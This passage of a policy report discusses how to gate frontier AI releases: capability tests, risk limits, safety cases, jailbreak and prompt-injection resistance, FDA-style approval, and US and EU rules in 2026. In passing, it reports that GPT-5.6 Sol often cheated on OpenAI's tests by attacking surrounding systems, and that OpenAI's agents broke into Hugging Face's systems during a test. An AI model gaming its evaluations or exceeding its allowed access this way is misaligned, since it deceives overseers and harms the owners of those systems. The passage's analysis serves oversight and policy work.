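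AISI has the same problem in cybersecurity. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model can process per task, because otherwise success rates are too high to calculate the length of task it can complete. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the results understate what models can do, so they aren't enough to clear a model for release.

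METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that the tasks AI could do reliably inside OpenAI grew in length much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Task length therefore probably overstates how well models handle messy work. This gives little reassurance about cybersecurity, because an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has succeeded.

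### A limit on the probability of harm

A gate can also limit harm directly, for example by requiring at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model enables a catastrophe. Google DeepMind refers to added expected harm in its critical levels but gives no number. Choosing a number means deciding how much risk the public should bear. CSIS recommends measuring added risk, as uplift trials do.

Tests alone can rarely show that a model meets a strict limit. If a test of 54,000 tasks found no serious incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000. At a million tasks a day, that would be up to 56 serious incidents daily.

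For rarer harms, the developer has to multiply several estimates. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to misuse a model, 5% get past its safeguards, and 2% of those succeed. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If each estimate is three times too low, the true figure is 0.27 a year, or about one every four years. The estimates are also linked, because groups that can defeat the safeguards are probably better than average at the rest of the attack.

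A limit on probability works well for frequent harms that the developer can count, but a catastrophe limit depends largely on judgement. The developer should publish a range for each estimate and pass the model only if the pessimistic total is below the limit.

### A structured argument for safety

Developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a structured argument, as Google DeepMind does in its safety cases. METR took a similar approach when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It checked whether the model fitted the trend in task length, estimated an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might be able to do within six months, and asked whether those capabilities would be enough to cause the harms it was considering. METR relied on the trend and on experience with earlier systems.

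The result can depend on the estimated trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. Starting from 12 hours, task length would reach 20 hours after half a year at the first rate and 29 hours at the second. An argument that required models to stay below 24 hours over that period would have held under the November estimate but failed under the February one. The next models exceeded both trends.

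Arguments that depend on many claims are also fragile. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Expert agreement doesn't remove the problem. For example, an argument that no model released in 2026 could break into Zero Energy would have matched AISI's own expectation.

The developer should therefore list the observations that would invalidate each claim, and agree to suspend the release if any of them occurs. An outside reviewer should look for missing claims, because an argument can be sound on every danger it covers and still omit the most important one.

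### Testing the safeguards instead

If a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, the deployment decision can depend on how well its safeguards hold up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's refusals. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A gate can therefore set a minimum number of hours that experts must need to find a jailbreak, even when the hazard has no human reference level.

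The minimum would have to be high. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 advanced systems, and Transformer reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. An attacker needs to find a jailbreak only once and can then share it. AI agents could also do the searching, and if they did, several hours of expert effort may not be much of an obstacle.

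A high rate of resistance to individual attacks can also be misleading. OpenAI tested Astra against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. In another OpenAI test, a model passes only if it withstands every one of a set number of attacks. That test is a better basis for a gate, provided it includes as many attacks as a real attacker might attempt.

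Safeguards on one company's model also can't stop people from using another model. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Good safeguards give defenders time to prepare until then, and the gate's owner should plan for what to do once open-weight models catch up.

### Matching the yardstick to the hazard

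The table gives a usable standard for each kind of hazard. Most gates will need more than one standard, with a structured argument to connect them.

| Why there is no human level | Example | Usable yardstick | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the task | A model copying itself and staying running | Fixed tasks for each step and for the whole sequence | Which steps the model must fail, and over how many attempts |
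| Testing people would be illegal or unethical | An attack on a power network | A cyber range or another harmless stand-in | The highest acceptable success rate and lowest acceptable cost per success |
| The danger lies in number and speed | Mass fraud | The chance of at least one success across many attempts | The number of attempts, time and money a realistic attacker has |
| The question is what the model tends to do | Agents breaking into other companies' systems | Serious incidents per million tasks, with earlier models as a check | The highest acceptable number of incidents a year at expected use |
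| Models are past the best people | Persuasion by text | Size of the lasting effect and number of people reached, plus tests of the safeguards | When to measure the effect, and how many expert hours the safeguards must withstand |

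## Whether staged medical approval can work for general-purpose models

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has reviewed the trial results and approved it. Several groups have asked whether a regulator could have the same power over general-purpose models. Such approval could work for a hospital assistant built on one of these models, because that product resembles the devices the FDA already authorises. It suits the model itself much less, because the developer also sells the model to programmers, students and other customers.

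### Three studies of an "FDA for AI"

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls the FDA's method approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next stage. A rule that only requires firms to report test results doesn't qualify, because a firm can release its product whatever the results are.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes the most detailed proposal. It starts from the FDA's treatment of the highest-risk medical devices, and would place approval gates on both general-purpose models and high-risk products built from them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that FDA methods suit finished applications better than the models they are built on, but takes no position on whether to create a new agency. Carpenter and Ezell set out what a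 regulator would need for approval to work, but they don't endorse approval either.

| Stage | Ada Lovelace Institute | AI Now Institute | Carpenter and Ezell: what the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice of large training runs; documentation of the data | Documentation of the model and its data | A way to detect large training runs, perhaps through the companies that supply computing power |
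| Release of the model | Outside audits, possibly a limited trial release, then approval | Possibly supervision like that of banks, whose failures can spread | A clear definition of a new model, sight of every test, and tests that measure the real dangers |
| High-risk use | A second approval, from the regulator for that sector | Proof that the product is safe and that it works | Deployers with enough access to the model to test what they build |
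| After release | Reports of incidents and near misses; suspension or withdrawal of harmful models | Active monitoring of systems in use | A way to find and stop unapproved versions, including foreign ones |

The two institutes differ most over the model's release. AI Now thinks it may be impossible to list a base model's possible harms in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that this is hard, but argues that once companies have built products on a model, those products already share its faults. It would start with light approval requirements and heavy disclosure, then set firm thresholds as the regulator learned more. This is a sensible way to learn, but in the early years developers wouldn't know what standard they had to meet.

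AI Now also wants developers to prove that their products have some benefit, which the developers' own danger thresholds don't require. Drug regulators can accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill only because trials measure benefit as well as harm.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval may not exist yet but could develop. The US drug law of 1906 let officials act only against products already on sale. Congress required proof of safety before sale in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. These changes took 56 years, and an AI regulator may not have that long to learn. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms might be hard to recover from.

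### The analogy, point by point

The FDA approves a product for a stated use, but a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Defenders of the analogy propose approving models separately for particular uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which compares models to off-the-shelf software, suggests that companies could put an approved model into ordinary products, but anyone who wanted to use it in a critical energy system would also need the energy regulator's approval. This works when a company declares the use, but it doesn't cover someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain, or an attacker, who won't apply for approval.

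Misuse also weakens the comparison with drug trials, because a trial can recruit the kind of patient who will later take the drug, but a developer cannot recruit a sample of the people who would misuse a model. The usual answer is staged access, in which vetted researchers get the model first. If 200 vetted laboratories used a model for three months without incident, that would be useful evidence about accidents and everyday errors, but almost none about misuse, because the vetting would have excluded the people most likely to attempt it. Staged access helps against misuse mainly by giving defenders time to prepare.

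Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell's example is liver damage, which doctors can measure and whose probability they can estimate. Nobody can estimate the rate of AI-enabled pandemics this way. Testers who attack a model to find its faults tend to try only what they have already imagined, much as the bank stress tests before 2008 left out a severe enough fall in house prices.

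Medicine also relies on surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters, such as tumour shrinkage for survival. Tests on a cyber range similarly stand in for real attacks. Researchers can check a medical surrogate against what later happens to patients, and cyberattacks are common enough for similar checks. There is almost no real-world evidence for checking surrogates for engineered pandemics.

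Unlike a drug's molecule, a model's behaviour can change after approval. This happens when the developer updates the model, a customer trains it further, or somebody adds better tools, as Microsoft did with MAI-DxO. The FDA's advance approval of planned changes suits products that one company controls, but it can't cover open-weight models, because anyone can change them.

The most serious difference between drugs and general-purpose models is who gets hurt. A dangerous drug mostly harms people who chose to take it and hoped to benefit. A model that helps one user attack a hospital harms patients who never used it, so neither consent nor a benefit to the user can justify the risk. Models can also cause harm before release. A failed drug usually goes unused, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, but thieves could copy an unreleased model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during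 a test. A regulator that acted only at release would be too late to prevent these harms.

Some models are easier to recall than drugs. A drug company has to find every bottle, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everybody in an evening, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Conditional release therefore suits hosted models. The regulator grants a temporary approval, which lapses unless the developer delivers further evidence. The lapse should be automatic, because companies may not deliver the evidence they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

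### One model that needs two approvals

GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model that researchers have also tested as a medical adviser. In the Polish consultations, its first diagnosis was right more often than the physicians'. If a hospital group wanted Sol to suggest diagnoses to its primary care physicians, those physicians would be the relevant experts to compare it with. If Sol did well against them on realistic cases, that could justify a supervised study, and then a randomised trial of physicians with and without Sol. If the group wanted Sol to replace referrals, it would have to compare Sol with specialists instead.

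None of this would help a regulator worried about cyberattacks. Sol also solved some of Irregular's hacking challenges, and often tried to cheat in OpenAI's tests by attacking the surrounding systems. A model with the same hacking ability could be much better or much worse at diagnosis. To judge the hazard, the regulator needs to know how much more attackers can do with Sol, and physicians' accuracy is irrelevant to that. If anything, a high medical score is worrying, because models that reason better about patients often reason better about software too.

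A security review also doesn't show how well a model performs in medicine. The US government approved GPT-5.6 for broad release in July 2026, but that approval gave hospitals no evidence about the model's treatment plans.

The two approvals can still affect each other. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable pass some biology requests to a less capable model, so a doctor who asks Fable about an infection could get an answer from a model the hospital never tested. Anthropic made these transfers much rarer in August 2026, so a hospital that had validated Fable in July could have been using a noticeably different product after that, although nobody had changed its medical features. Medical approval should therefore apply to the model with its safeguards on, and a change to the safeguards should count as a change to the device.

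### Rules in force in late 2026

In the United States, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

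President Trump signed the order on 2 June. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes a much blunter intervention ten days later. After Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and it restored Fable 5 after 19 days. Only approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

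On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing. That description is fair because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the government has gained a veto without public rules for the tests. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who can see it among the unknowns.

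A separate accord between the administration and AI companies adds some outside oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies, which include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

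The EU relies on duties rather than permission. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to:

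- assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation
- define measurable risk tiers, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable
- have independent evaluators test the model, with some exceptions
- send the Commission's AI Office a safety report, normally by the time the model goes on sale
- report serious incidents

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before launch, so this is not approval regulation. However, the Commission can later require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

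One exception to independent testing covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create materially different dangers or score higher on relevant quick tests, beyond a negligible margin. The reference must be a model whose risks the developer has already assessed and found acceptable, or one that was on sale before the code came out. This saves repeated work on small variants. But the developer makes the original judgement of safety, so an error in that judgement can carry over to every model that relies on it.

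None of these public rules sets its threshold at a human expert's level. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced existing models. Anthropic also used other models as the comparison in the dispute over Fable, arguing that they could already do what the Amazon researchers had shown. Developers can still use an expert comparison under the EU code, because they write their own risk tiers. The classified US benchmark may also include one, but outsiders can't check.

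Proposals since June 2026 are narrower than an FDA for AI. The Atlantic Council article recommends public criteria for restricting a model, with safety reviews by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already tests frontier models. Before suspending public access, officials would have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review. Unlike drug law, which requires a company to justify selling a drug, these plans would require the government to justify stopping a model.

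### The case against approval in advance

Delaying a model that is good at finding software flaws reduces the developer's sales and also leaves defenders without it while attackers' tools improve. If open-weight models catch up with Astra during 2027, as the National Cyber Security Centre expects, defenders will have had a lead of 4 to 16 months. A 30-day hold would have used up 6% to 25% of that lead. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that US limits on release could help Chinese competitors. An earlier draft of the US order allowed 90 days, which *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* describes as longer than an entire product cycle.

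A short review can avoid most of this delay if it overlaps with the developer's own final tests. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be Critical, so a 30-day government review that began with the warning would have added three days. Requiring medical-style trials before general release would still cause a long delay, since even the quick Penda trial needed 14 weeks to enrol and follow its patients. It makes more sense to require trials only for medical use and let the developer sell the model for other purposes in the meantime.

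Approval can also protect large companies from competition. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns of a "competitive moat", and the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that drug trials costing tens of millions of dollars favour large firms. A $20 million review would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one. A threshold based on capability would exempt most small developers. Those that build dangerous models should still be reviewed, because a company's small size doesn't make its model safer.

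This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works partly because a few large firms dominate the market, which makes them easier to watch. If so, a regulator has a reason to welcome the concentration that critics fear. Secret rules also favor large firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the US framework are large, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Publishing the criteria would remove that advantage. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

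Approval based on weak tests may also create false confidence. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release as they stand. The tests catch seven of them, but also stop 18 of the 90 harmless models. Then 18 of the regulator's 25 refusals are mistakes, and three dangerous models go on sale with official approval.

Without the tests, all 10 dangerous models would be released. The tests stop seven of them but also hold back 18 harmless models, so they are worth having if releasing a dangerous model is at least 2.6 times as harmful as holding back a harmless one (18 ÷ 7). That is very likely if the delay is a month and a dangerous model could help with a mass attack, but much less likely if the delay is a year and the hazard is modest. False confidence would cancel the reduction in danger only if it made each of the three approved dangerous models more than 3.3 times as harmful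 (10 ÷ 3), for example because users dropped other precautions.

AEI prefers standards that emerge from industry practice because they can adapt as the technology changes. Regulators tend to adapt slowly, but the companies that would write these standards profit from releasing models, and Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold a month before launching Fable 5. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator with a veto gives firms a reason to test more.

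The hardest objection to answer is that officials could abuse the power to approve models. The James Madison Institute argues that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government justified the Fable order with verbal evidence and no reported expert-led evaluation. The Center for American Progress wants more regulation than either, but fears that a president could secretly give one party early access to a model before an election. Written findings, deadlines and court review would restrain a formal order but do little about informal pressure of the kind that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court.
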